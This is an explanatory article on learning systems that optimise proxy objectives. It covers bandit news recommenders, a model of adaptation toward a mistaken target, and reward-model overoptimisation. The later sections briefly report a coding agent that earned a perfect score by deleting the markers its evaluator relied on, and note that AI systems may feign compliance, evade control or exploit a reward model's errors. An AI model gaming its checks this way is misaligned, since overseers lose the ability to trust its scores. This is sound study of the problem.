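# Machine-learning models that improve against a fixed objective, and what their feedback can say about the objective

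## How a model learns from feedback, and what stays fixed

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a procedure adjusts a program's behaviour using examples or results, instead of programmers writing out every rule. An adaptive model changes its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its outputs) or its choices in response to feedback on its earlier outputs. The change may happen in training, before anyone uses the model, or during use. Spam filters, recommendation systems, game-playing programs and chatbots are all examples.

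The objective is the quantity that designers want learning to raise or lower, such as a reward, a loss, or a business figure like sales. Feedback is the signal that the learning process computes from the objective to indicate how well an output did. A policy is the rule a model uses to choose an output or action in each situation, often expressed as a probability for each option. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use as the objective in place of what they want. Most objectives are proxies to some degree, because the learning process needs a number and the things people want from a machine, such as a useful answer or a comfortable house, are seldom numbers.

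### The learning cycle

A model receives an input and produces an output. A scoring procedure applies the objective to that output and returns a numerical score. An update rule uses this score to change the model's parameters slightly, in a direction that should improve the score. The model produces its next output with the new parameters, and the cycle repeats, often many millions of times.

In supervised learning, the designers supply a correct answer with each example, and the score is a loss, which measures how far the output is from that answer. Suppose a forecasting model outputs 18 degrees for a day when the recorded temperature was 21. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 9. The update changes the parameters so that the same input yields, say, 19, which reduces the loss to 4. The recorded temperature stays at 21 throughout. If the recorded temperatures are too high because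 the thermometer stood in direct sun, the model learns to make forecasts that are too high.

A loss can leave out things that matter as much as what it includes. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, the philosopher of science Florian Boge examines AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. The main part of its loss is an average distance between the atoms of the predicted structure and those of the real one. No part of the loss concerns the forces that fold a protein, or how folding happens so fast. Biologists got accurate structures, but some complained that they had gained no deeper understanding of the mechanism. Boge does not find this case very worrying, since the designers knowingly put prediction first, and later experiments suggest that the model may have learned something like an energy function anyway. He worries more about designers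 who leave out what they wanted without noticing. He also points out that biased data can do similar harm even when the loss is sensible.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries an output or a series of actions and receives a reward for it, but is not shown the correct answer. The reward covers only what was tried, so the model has to try different options and shift its policy towards those that score well.

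### One update with two possible outputs

Policy-gradient methods make that shift directly, by adjusting the probabilities in the policy. Ronald Williams's *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) introduced a family of these methods called REINFORCE and showed that their adjustments lie along the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which expected reward increases most steeply.

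Take a help-desk program with two possible replies to the same request, A and B. It holds one adjustable number for each, θ_A and θ_B, which *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) terms action preferences. The softmax formula converts preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

Both preferences start at 0, so each reply has a probability of 0.5. The program draws a reply at random according to these probabilities, and the draw is A. The scorer returns a reward R. In the form that *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) sets out, the update is then

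$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + \eta\,(1 - \pi(A))\,(R - b), \qquad \theta_B \leftarrow \theta_B - \eta\,\pi(B)\,(R - b)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and b is a baseline, the level that separates good rewards from bad ones. Suppose η = 1 (large, but it keeps the sums easy), b = 0 and R = 1. Then θ_A rises to 0.5 and θ_B falls to −0.5, and the softmax formula gives A a probability of 0.73. If the program draws A a second time and the reward is still 1, the probability rises to 0.82, and after a third time it rises to 0.87. The steps shrink because the factor 1 − π(A) shrinks.

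A low score for B can also make A more likely. If the baseline is 0.5 and the program starts again from the same point, draws B and receives 0, the reward is half a point below the baseline. B then becomes less likely, and the probability of A rises to 0.62 although the program never tried A.

Averaging over both possible draws gives the expected change in θ_A:

$$\eta\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

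where r_A and r_B are the average rewards of the two replies. The baseline has cancelled out. On average the policy moves towards whichever reply scores higher, and the only facts about the replies that affect the movement are their scores.

The procedure takes R as a given number, so the update is the same whether R comes from a delighted customer, a customer who pressed the wrong button, or a scoring program with a bug. If the scorer gives the 1 to B instead, the same arithmetic brings B to 0.73. An undeserved score does not slow the procedure, and it has been proved mathematically that a learner can approach a wrong target as fast as a right one.

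In longer tasks, too, the rewards are inputs to the update, and no step of the update revises them. A game or a conversation consists of many actions, and the algorithm adds up the rewards that follow, usually counting later ones for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the update makes the whole sequence more likely if this sum, called the return, is positive, and less likely otherwise. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a return of +1 raises the probability of the action that the agent took in a given state.

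### Three questions about a learning system

Because the score is an input, asking whether a model is working can mean at least three things. Suppose a family buys a heating controller that learns when to fire the boiler. Its designers want the household to be comfortable, and they score the controller by how close the reading on a hallway sensor stays to 20 degrees.

The *performance question* is whether the model is doing better by the objective it was given. The controller keeps the hallway within half a degree of the target 70 per cent of the time in its first week and 95 per cent of the time by its sixth, so its log is enough to establish that it has improved. Feedback works very well for this sort of question because it is frequent and easy to collect, and it directly measures how well the model meets the objective.

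The *proxy question* is whether the objective tracks what its designers want. The family spends its evenings in a living room on the north side of the house, where it is 17 degrees. The log will never record this because the room has no sensor. Somebody has to feel cold and complain, or measure the temperature there. Either would provide outside evidence, which is an observation or judgement about the results that does not come from the objective being optimised.

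The *goal question* is whether what the designers want is the right thing to want. Suppose every room has a sensor and everyone is comfortable from October to April. The gas bill may still leave the family less money for food, or the family may come to think it should burn less gas and wear jumpers. Measurements such as the bill help answer the question, but they do not settle how much comfort is worth.

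The second and third questions are sometimes hard to tell apart. If the designers had wanted comfort at a reasonable cost all along, the gas bill would be evidence against the proxy but not against the goal. Separating the two questions requires a statement of what the designers wanted, preferably one they wrote before the results came in.

### Wiener's warning and the thermostat

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes machines that played checkers by giving numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained or lost. The learning versions paused from time to time to work out which weights best separated the games they had won from those they had lost, then played on with the new weights. What counted as a win stayed the same as the weights changed. After 10 to 20 hours of play, these machines could beat the person who had programmed them.

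In checkers that does no harm, because the player wants to win. Wiener was concerned with cases where winning differs from what people want. He reasoned that nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, so its makers would train it on war games. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive. He also gave the simpler example of a bottle factory run for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

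By the factory's own measure, those six months were a success. The owner's bank balance did give him outside evidence, but too late. Wiener put great weight on this delay. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He therefore warned that where people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is the proxy question, since the factory owner is not wrong to want a profitable business, but his machine optimizes for something else.

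In *Organizational Learning II*, Argyris and Schön (1996) restate a similar distinction about how people in organisations learn, which they had been developing since the 1970s. In single-loop learning, people detect an error and change their methods or assumptions, but keep the values that define success. For example, when sales fall short of the target, the marketing managers devise a new campaign. In double-loop learning, people change the values as well. Argyris and Schön insist that getting better at a task may be good or bad depending on the task, citing Adolf Eichmann's bureaucracy, which grew more efficient at sending its victims to the gas chambers.

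They illustrate the two loops with a thermostat, an example borrowed from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In the single loop, the system opens and closes a valve to hold the temperature within the limits of a setting. In the double loop, the setting changes, and the system then holds the new temperature just as well. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) goes further and describes a thermostat that questions its order to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The first version fits the learning cycle above better, because the valve's corrections never change the setting, although somebody may.

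The distinction has two levels, but the heating example needed three. Moving the sensor from the hallway to the living room changes what the system corrects against without changing the family's aim. Turning the heating down to save gas changes the aim. Both changes go beyond adjusting the boiler, but they require different evidence.

Argyris and Schön also describe how success under the old values can bring those values into doubt. A chemical firm sets up a research division to produce growth. The division succeeds, but its inventions would take the firm into consumer goods, a business its managers do not know. The better the division performs, the harder it becomes to reconcile growth with the managers' wish for predictable operations. The managers notice this because they hold both norms and the division's results have brought the two into conflict. Even then, the firm may not learn, because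 one faction may simply overpower the other.

### Schaul's closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Schaul imagines a learning agent in a closed system, with no inputs or outputs. An outside observer assesses the agent's performance, and the true purpose of the exercise is what that observer cares about. The observer's assessments can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from proxies inside it, such as losses, reward functions or stored preference data. If a proxy is badly designed, or becomes exploitable as the agent improves, the process drifts away from what the observer intended. Schaul denies that reinforcement learning's reputed ability to correct itself helps here, because "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself".

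This is a position paper with a conceptual argument. Schaul thinks that an agent in a closed system could master any capability, given well-aligned feedback, broad enough experience and enough computing power. In his example, an agent writes mathematical proofs, a program checks them, and the agent earns +1 for each verified new proof of a statement on a list. The observer only wants to know whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The reward is a good proxy because a proof checker is hard to fool, and Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty for this reason. He finds no current form of feedback sufficient for language in general. Human preferences would be aligned with the observer "by definition" (a generous assumption, since people can misjudge what serves them), but collecting them opens the system. A reward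 model, a program that learns to imitate those preferences, can be part of a closed system, but an agent can exploit its mistakes.

Part of the claim is true by definition, since no amount of learning can bring in the observer's judgement once it has been shut out. Systems in everyday use are rarely closed in this sense, because engineers read complaints, customers leave and regulators ask for records. Schaul himself expects the builders of very capable systems to keep checking them and to intervene during training. Some methods also treat the stated reward only as evidence of what people want, though they too need a fixed rule for weighing that evidence.

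Systems with more than one internal measure pose a harder challenge. If two proxies that used to rise together diverge, the system's own data show that something has changed, much as the chemical firm's two norms did, but not which proxy has gone wrong or whether either was good to begin with.

Schaul's statement can therefore be tested against working systems. It would count against the statement if a system's own feedback had led its operators to discover that the objective was poor, without any outside complaint, audit or second standard. Cases support the statement when the scores kept improving as the fault grew, and people found the fault by looking at something the scores did not measure.

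## A news page that learns which stories get clicked

Feedback works well for choosing a news website's lead story because the site has few candidates and thousands of visitors, each of whom either clicks on the story or doesn't. In 2009, Yahoo's front page had a panel called the Today Module, which showed four stories and highlighted one with a large picture. Human editors chose the pool of stories, which changed every hour. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used visits to this panel to test LinUCB, an algorithm that picks the highlighted story separately for each visitor. Companies still run this algorithm.

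### Choosing one story and seeing one result

Li and colleagues treat the task as a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines can find out what each one pays only by playing it. In each round, the algorithm receives a description of the visitor and the available stories (the context), chooses one story, and gets a reward of 1 for a click or 0 otherwise. It doesn't find out whether the visitor would have clicked on any of the other stories. A story's average reward is its click-through rate, the share of its viewers who click on it.

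Suppose a page has 10,000 visits and two stories, one with a click rate of 6 per cent and the other with 4 per cent. An even split gives 300 + 200 = 500 clicks, and sending everyone to the better story gives 600. Nobody knows beforehand which story is better, so the page has to use some visits to find out. If it tries each story on 1,000 visitors and shows the winner to the other 8,000, it gets about 580 clicks when the trial picks the right story, which happens about 98 times in 100. A trial of only 100 visitors per story uses fewer visits but picks the wrong story about one time in four, which lowers the average to roughly 550 clicks. Researchers call the trial visits exploration and the use of the best estimate so far exploitation, and too much of either loses clicks.

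Using the context can raise the total further. Suppose half the visitors follow sport, and they click on the first story 9 per cent of the time and on the second 2 per cent. The other half click on the first 3 per cent of the time and on the second 6 per cent. The averages are still 6 and 4 per cent, but showing each group the story it clicks on more often produces 450 + 300 = 750 clicks.

### How LinUCB picks a story

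LinUCB starts from features, a list of numbers that describes the user. Yahoo held over 1,000 facts about each user, including sex, age band, location and past behaviour on its sites. Li and colleagues condensed these into a list of six numbers, x. Five measure how closely the user resembles each of five typical groups of readers, and the sixth is always 1.

The simpler version of LinUCB assumes that a story's click rate is a weighted sum of these features, with separate weights for every story. It estimates the weights by ridge regression, a way of fitting a line that keeps the weights small while data are scarce. For each story *a* it stores a matrix A_a, which records what kinds of reader have seen the story, and a vector b_a, which records what kinds have clicked on it. The matrix starts as the identity matrix and the vector starts at zero. The story's score for a visitor is then

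$$p_a = x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}, \qquad \hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$$

The first term is the estimated click rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when few readers like this one have seen the story. The designers set its size through α. Together the terms make an upper confidence bound (the UCB in the name), an optimistic but plausible guess at the click rate. LinUCB shows the story with the highest score and receives the reward r. It then updates only that story's records, adding xxᵀ to A_a and rx to b_a.

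If the constant 1 is the only feature, A_a is one plus the number of times the page has shown the story, and b_a is the number of clicks. An old story with 9,999 showings and 600 clicks has an estimated rate of 600/10,000, or 6 per cent. With α = 1, its bonus is 1/√10,000, or one percentage point, so it scores 7 per cent. A newer story with 399 showings and 16 clicks has an estimated rate of 4 per cent, but its bonus is 1/√400, or five points, so it scores 9 per cent and LinUCB shows it. If readers keep clicking on it at 4 per cent, its bonus falls to three points after about 1,100 showings in total, and the old story returns to the top.

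A cruder method, ε-greedy, shows a random story in a fixed share of visits and the story with the highest estimated click rate in the rest. Its random picks include stories already known to get few clicks as often as new ones. Li and colleagues also built a hybrid LinUCB in which the stories share some weights, so clicks on one story help estimate the click rates of others.

### Replaying the log

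It is hard to test such an algorithm on a log of past visits, because the log records each visitor's reaction to only one story. Li and colleagues addressed this by using a portion of Yahoo's traffic for which the page had picked the highlighted story at random. For each visit in the log, they had the algorithm choose a story. If its choice matched the story actually shown, they counted the visitor's response and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they skipped the visit. With 20 stories in the pool, this keeps about one visit in 20. Because the logged stories were picked at random, the remaining visits are a fair sample of those the algorithm would have had on the live page, as long as visits are independent of one another and readers' tastes don't change.

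They tuned the algorithms on 4.7 million visits from 1 May 2009 and tested them on about 36 million from 3 to 9 May. The figures below are for the larger part of the traffic, where the page shows the story with the highest current estimated click rate. The algorithms explore only in the smaller part. Yahoo kept its real click rates secret, so the rates are given relative to choosing stories at random, which has a rate of 1.

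| Method | Click rate, all data | Gain over ε-greedy | Click rate, 1% of data | Gain over ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features | 1.596 | – | 1.234 | – |
| Separate UCB for each of five reader groups | 1.781 | 11.6% | 1.398 | 13.3% |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 1.795 | 12.5% | 1.382 | 12.0% |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 8.4% | 1.482 | 20.1% |

The study's headline result is the 12.5 per cent improvement from adding personal features to a method that already learns which stories are popular. That method alone beat random choice by 60 per cent. Sorting readers into five groups did nearly as well as LinUCB, probably because most readers were close to one group. The hybrid was the best of the four when data were scarce.

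These gains come from a log, and a live page might have behaved differently. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, checked the replay method against live traffic over ten days in November 2009. When they counted repeated views of a story by the same person as one view, a policy's replayed click rates came very close to its live ones. The match was looser for learning algorithms, because Yahoo sometimes forced a story onto the live page for business reasons and did not log it. This shifted the live click rates of different algorithms by similar proportions, so the replay could still rank them. The live comparison did not include LinUCB, but it supports using replay to compare methods, and the 12.5 per cent figure is such a comparison.

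### What a regret guarantee promises

Regret is the shortfall against the best available policy, and here the unit is clicks. In the two-story example, the even split has a regret of 100 clicks and the trial with 1,000 visitors per story has a regret of about 20. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of a modified LinUCB is at most of the order of

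$$\sqrt{T d \,\ln^3\!\big(K T \ln(T)/\delta\big)}$$

where T is the number of visits, d the number of features and K the number of stories. The logarithm grows slowly, so the bound grows roughly with the square root of T. Four times as many visits about double the total regret that the bound allows, which halves the regret per visit. In the long run the algorithm does almost as well as if it had known the right weights from the start. Chu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

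The 2011 proof covers a modified version of LinUCB because the original algorithm's later estimates depend on its earlier results, which breaks the statistical independence the proof requires. For plain LinUCB, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a somewhat weaker bound, roughly d times the square root of T. The 2011 proof also assumes that expected rewards are a weighted sum of the features, which is at best roughly true of people reading news.

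The guarantee is relative to the reward the designers chose. The proof works for any reward between 0 and 1 that meets its assumptions, so it would also hold if the designers rewarded the algorithm for showing stories that nobody clicked on. The guarantee is also relative to the pool of stories. If the pool held only twenty celebrity rumours, zero regret would mean always showing the rumour that gets the most clicks. Yahoo's editors filled the pool with stories they thought were good, so they had judged quality before the algorithm chose anything.

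### Bandits in 2025 and 2026

Most recent recommenders rely on neural networks. According to *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026), several popular designs do no exploration at all and can get stuck on a poor policy. Bandit algorithms add this exploration. In *Designing for the Next Click*, Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026) used one called LinUCB, with separate weights, at the retailer Target to choose seven of 18 rows of product recommendations and put them in order. The reward is 1 for a click. In a live test of almost two weeks, the click rate was 4.9 per cent higher on the website and 2.4 per cent higher in the app than with a fixed order.

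Spotify has used a contextual bandit since March 2025 to set the mix of music and podcasts on its home page. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses a neural network to predict engagement and explores in 1.5 per cent of cases. Its reward is 1 if the user plays or otherwise engages with anything in the list. In a live test against a mix based on each user's past 90 days, the share of podcast recommendations that led to a stream rose by 36.6 per cent, and total listening rose by 1.28 per cent.

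Replay is also still used. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a shopping marketplace that uses LinUCB to choose push messages and sends 10 per cent of them at random. Its engineers replay that random slice to compare several candidate rewards. The replay can show how each reward would have changed the messages, but the engineers need another standard to decide which reward is right.

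### Why clicks work, and what a judgement of worth lacks

Clicks are frequent. Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026) puts Yahoo's yearly total of user signals, such as searches and clicks on news articles, at 18 trillion. Clicks also arrive quickly. In 2009, one of Yahoo's live systems updated its click estimates every five minutes, so new clicks could correct a mistaken estimate before it did much damage. Clicks on different stories are also comparable. A click on a football report and a click on a budget story both count as 1, so the algorithm can rank the two stories by dividing each one's clicks by the number of times it was shown.

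Finally, the system can attribute each click to its choice of which story to show that reader. A bandit doesn't have to work out which of many moves led to the result, as a game-playing program does when it wins a game after forty moves. Designers have to protect this property, since people click more on whatever is at the top. Li and colleagues counted only clicks on the highlighted story for this reason, and Target's system can adjust its rewards for position.

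A news page may be worth having because, for instance, it leaves its readers better informed. A reader may consider whether it is worth having only once a year, when the subscription comes up for renewal. The value of a report on a cracked bridge may become clear only months later, when the council closes the bridge. Readers who come for court reporting and readers who come for recipes have no common unit for measuring the page's value, and they may disagree about what a news page is for.

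A page's value may also depend on more than its individual stories. One publisher told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that its professional readers had resisted heavy personalisation, saying "We want to be reading everything our peers are reading". They value everybody getting the same page, which a click on one story can't measure. Another publisher had automated a newsletter after its editor left, and the click rate did not change. An executive there counted the saved labour as a win, but worried that the newsletter no longer felt distinct and wondered whether personalisation was doing anything for it. The unchanged click rate helped to raise that question, but more click data would not settle it.

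Slower measures can narrow this gap. Rath and colleagues also tracked sales, which their reward left out, and the rate of completed orders on the website rose by 2.8 per cent along with the clicks. Because a shop wants orders, this is some evidence that clicks are a useful proxy. They still plan to add sales measures to the reward, and Feijer and colleagues say that their own reward covers only short-term engagement. Adding measures also means deciding how much weight to give each one. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a system at Dream11, a fantasy-sports company, whose designers gave revenue a weight of 1.0 and engagement and retention 0.5 each. The bandit learns which contests to offer under those weights, but its rewards cannot show whether retention should have had a weight of 0.8 instead.

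People can also turn their judgement into numbers and give those to the algorithm. The *New York Times* uses contextual bandits on its home page. In Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), its data scientist Zhen Yang explains that editors can rank stories by importance, pin a story to the top, and guarantee every story a minimum number of showings before the algorithm takes over. Higher minimums tend to lower overall engagement. The *Times* runs live tests to measure how much a given minimum reduces engagement, and its editors help decide how much of a reduction to accept for the sake of a story that few people click on.

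## A mathematical model of improvement toward the wrong target

In a mathematical model, the true aim and the mistaken one are both numbers chosen by the modeller, so the distance between them can be calculated exactly. Nobody can do this for a news page that chases clicks, because nobody can write down the page's true worth as a number. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering built such a model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (draft dated 20 November 2026). Most of the paper is about how quickly a population adapts after its surroundings change, but one theorem covers a population whose efforts to improve itself are aimed at the wrong target.

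### Growth and regret

The model uses ideas from evolutionary biology. A lineage is a large group of individuals that inherit the same behaviour. Each individual takes action *a* with probability f and action *b* otherwise. The environment then turns out to be in one of two states. In the first, which occurs with probability p, everyone who chose *a* has m offspring and everyone who chose *b* has none. In the second, the outcomes are reversed. When the model is applied to AI, a generation stands for one cycle of improving a system, and growth stands for performance.

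The expected logarithm of a lineage's growth in one generation is

$$I_p(f) = \log m + p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

This is highest when f equals p. If the first state occurs 60 per cent of the time, a lineage does best when 60 per cent of its members choose *a*. If all of them chose *a*, the lineage would grow fastest in the first state but die out in the second.

Regret is again the shortfall against the best available behaviour, and here the unit is growth. Subtracting the formula's value at f from its highest value, at p, gives

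$$R_p(f) = p\log(p/f) + (1-p)\log\big((1-p)/(1-f)\big)$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one for each outcome, then averaging these logarithms using the true probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the regret is 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln 0.667, or 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could. Close to the optimum, regret rises with the square of the error.

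### Four steps and a mistaken target

Suppose the environment changes and the best behaviour moves from 0.4 to 0.6. A few individuals, one in 10,000 in Lo and Zhao's simulations, already behave in the new way. They form the adapted lineage, which never changes. Everyone else starts at 0.4 and tries to improve under the guidance of an evaluator. The evaluator has a target, p̃, which may differ from the true optimum p. Each generation goes through four steps:

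1. Search: the agent creates n variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap to p̃, up to a maximum of ρ.
2. Evaluation: the evaluator keeps the variant closest to p̃.
3. Learning: that variant closes a further fixed fraction, λ, of the gap that remains.
4. Selection: the state of the environment determines who has offspring, and the shares of the two lineages shift.

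The true optimum p affects only selection. When the target is correct, search and learning are much faster than selection. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99 per cent of the regret. Adding a learning step that closes 10 per cent of the gap cuts this to 22 generations, and adding a single search variant cuts it to about six.

Theorem 5 describes what happens when the target is wrong. By the evaluator's standard, the improving lineage's regret vanishes at the same exponential rate as it would with a correct target:

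$$-\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log R_{\tilde p}(f_t) = -2\log(1-\lambda) + 2G_n(\rho)$$

Here f_t is the lineage's behaviour in generation t, and G_n(ρ) is the contribution of search, which increases with the number of variants. By the true standard, the same lineage's regret settles at a positive value:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} R_p(f_t) = R_p(\tilde p) > 0$$

The population as a whole does recover, because the adapted lineage eventually outgrows the other. If f̄_t is the average behaviour of the whole population, then

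$$-\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log R_p(\bar f_t) = 2R_p(\tilde p)$$

Neither n nor λ appears in the last two formulas, so better search and faster learning do not remove the error or, in the long run, speed up the recovery.

Lo and Zhao say that they used AI systems to derive several of the paper's results and that they reviewed the work themselves. Readers can check the first two parts of the theorem by hand in the simplest case, where the lineage learns without searching.

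### A worked example

Let the lineage start at 0.4, the true optimum be 0.6 and the evaluator's target be 0.8. The learning step closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation, so

$$f_t = 0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.9^t$$

For these values, with the evaluator's standard at 0.8 and the true standard at 0.6, the regret formula gives the following figures.

| Generation | Behaviour f | Regret by the evaluator's target | True regret |
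|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.335 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.564 | 0.124 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 0.609 | 0.084 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.661 | 0.047 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 0.718 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.751 | 0.007 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 0.783 | 0.001 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.798 | below 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0 | 0.105 |

For the first seven generations both kinds of regret fall, because the lineage has to pass 0.6 on its way to 0.8. An engineer who compared the evaluator's score with real results during this period would conclude that the evaluator was good. At generation 7 the behaviour is almost exactly right, but the regret measured by the evaluator is still a quarter of its original value, so the engineer has reason to continue. From then on the score keeps improving while the behaviour gets worse. By generation 29 the true regret is higher than it was at the start.

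Search makes the turning point come earlier. If each generation has one variant that can close up to half the distance to the target, that distance shrinks by about a third per generation, and the lineage passes the true optimum around the second generation.

The damage depends on where the target lies. With a target of 0.65, true regret would fall from 0.081 at the start and settle at about 0.005, so an imperfect target can still be worth pursuing. With a target of 0.3, the lineage would move away from the optimum starting in the first generation.

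### Why selection corrects a small error slowly

Selection between the two lineages depends on the ratio of the adapted lineage's size to the improving lineage's. Once the improving lineage has settled near 0.8, a generation in the first state multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and a generation in the second state multiplies it by 0.4/0.2, or 2. The first state occurs 60 per cent of the time, so the ratio falls in most generations. It rises in the long run because the gains are larger than the losses. The logarithm of the ratio changes by an average of 0.6 ln 0.75 + 0.4 ln 2 per generation, which is 0.105, equal to the true regret.

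With a target of 0.65, the lineages behave almost alike, so the two multipliers are 0.92 and 1.14. The average change in the logarithm is only 0.0054. The adapted lineage takes about 22 generations to become ten times larger relative to the other when the target is 0.8, and about 427 when it is 0.65.

The smaller error slows population growth less in each generation but lasts longer, and in this model the two effects cancel out. If one individual in 10,000 is adapted at the start, the population will eventually be one ten-thousandth of the size it would have been if everyone had been adapted, whichever target the evaluator used.

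### Which assumptions are unrealistic

The model reduces behaviour to one number and a choice between two actions, but an AI system can go wrong in many ways at once. Every variant in the model moves toward the target, although in practice many attempted improvements make the score worse. The target, the learning rate and the amount of search stay fixed, and nobody steps in when the results look odd.

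The evaluator also measures distance to its target perfectly, so no system can fool it. By contrast, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, earned a perfect score by removing markers that its evaluator relied on. Lo and Zhao drop the assumption of perfect measurement in a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). In that paper, when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour systems that merely appear to comply or that evade control.

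The recovery depends on the model's least realistic assumption, that a lineage with exactly the right behaviour exists from the start and never changes. Without that lineage, there is nothing better to select. The commercial equivalent would be a rival product that already does the right thing and customers who can tell that it does, but no such rival exists if every company trains on the same faulty measure.

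The first two parts of the theorem require much weaker assumptions. They depend mainly on each improvement using p̃ and never p, which is also true of most training procedures. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a related result in an economic model of training on human feedback, where training can amplify an error in the reward. When objectives may change, Gans recommends training a system to make accurate predictions and applying preferences afterwards, which makes a mistaken preference easier to replace.

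### Two designers who write the same reward

Suppose two designers both set the evaluator's target at 0.8. The first wants 0.8, but the second wants 0.6 and has made a mistake. They use the same algorithm, starting point and environment. Both see the evaluator's regret fall from 0.335 toward zero, although only the first has succeeded.

This example generalises to any learning system. Let D be the full record of a run, including every output, score and parameter change. The reward, the algorithm, the starting point, the environment and some random draws determine D. The designer's aim is not on this list, because it can affect the run only through the reward, which is the same in both cases. The probability of any given record is therefore the same under either aim:

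$$P(D \mid \text{reward, first aim}) = P(D \mid \text{reward, second aim})$$

Any statistic computed from D therefore has the same distribution under both aims. If an alarm built from the feedback goes off in 5 per cent of runs where the reward is right, it will also go off in 5 per cent of runs where the same reward is wrong. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought the two aims equally likely before the run should still think so afterwards. More data does not help, because the two distributions are identical.

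This supports Schaul's claim that feedback cannot correct itself, even when the system is not closed. It assumes that the two designers write exactly the same reward and do not intervene in the run. Someone who wants 0.6 is more likely to write 0.6 than 0.8, so the choice of reward is some evidence about the aim, but the run adds nothing to that evidence. A strange pattern in the scores may also make an engineer suspicious, but that suspicion rests on the engineer's knowledge of the task, which comes from outside the feedback.

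Outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. The second designer could measure how fast the lineage grows in the real environment and find that 0.6 does better. If she reads the outputs and sees that they are not what she wanted, that judgement is also outside evidence. The outputs are in the record, but the argument concerns only what anyone can compute from the record without knowing the aim.

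In Lo and Zhao's model, selection serves as outside evidence because it depends on actual offspring, not on the evaluator. But selection favours growth, so if the first designer wanted 0.8 for some other reason, selection would gradually eliminate the behaviour she wanted. In the companion paper's starker example, AI systems multiply according to how well they compete and how much people help them. Selection can then favour systems that do people some good, but too little for the human population to survive. The model assumes an answer to the goal question of whether growth is the right thing to want.

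### An experiment with a known right answer

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, had already found the same rise and fall in a laboratory experiment on language models, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Companies often train chatbots against a reward model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Too much training against the reward model can make the chatbot's answers worse, but measuring this effect precisely would take a great many human judgements.

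Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which defined what counted as a good answer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how the quality of its answers changed.

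They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point, the researchers took the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. They wrote d for its square root and found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

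$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then declines. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than they were before optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later tested n up to 60,000.

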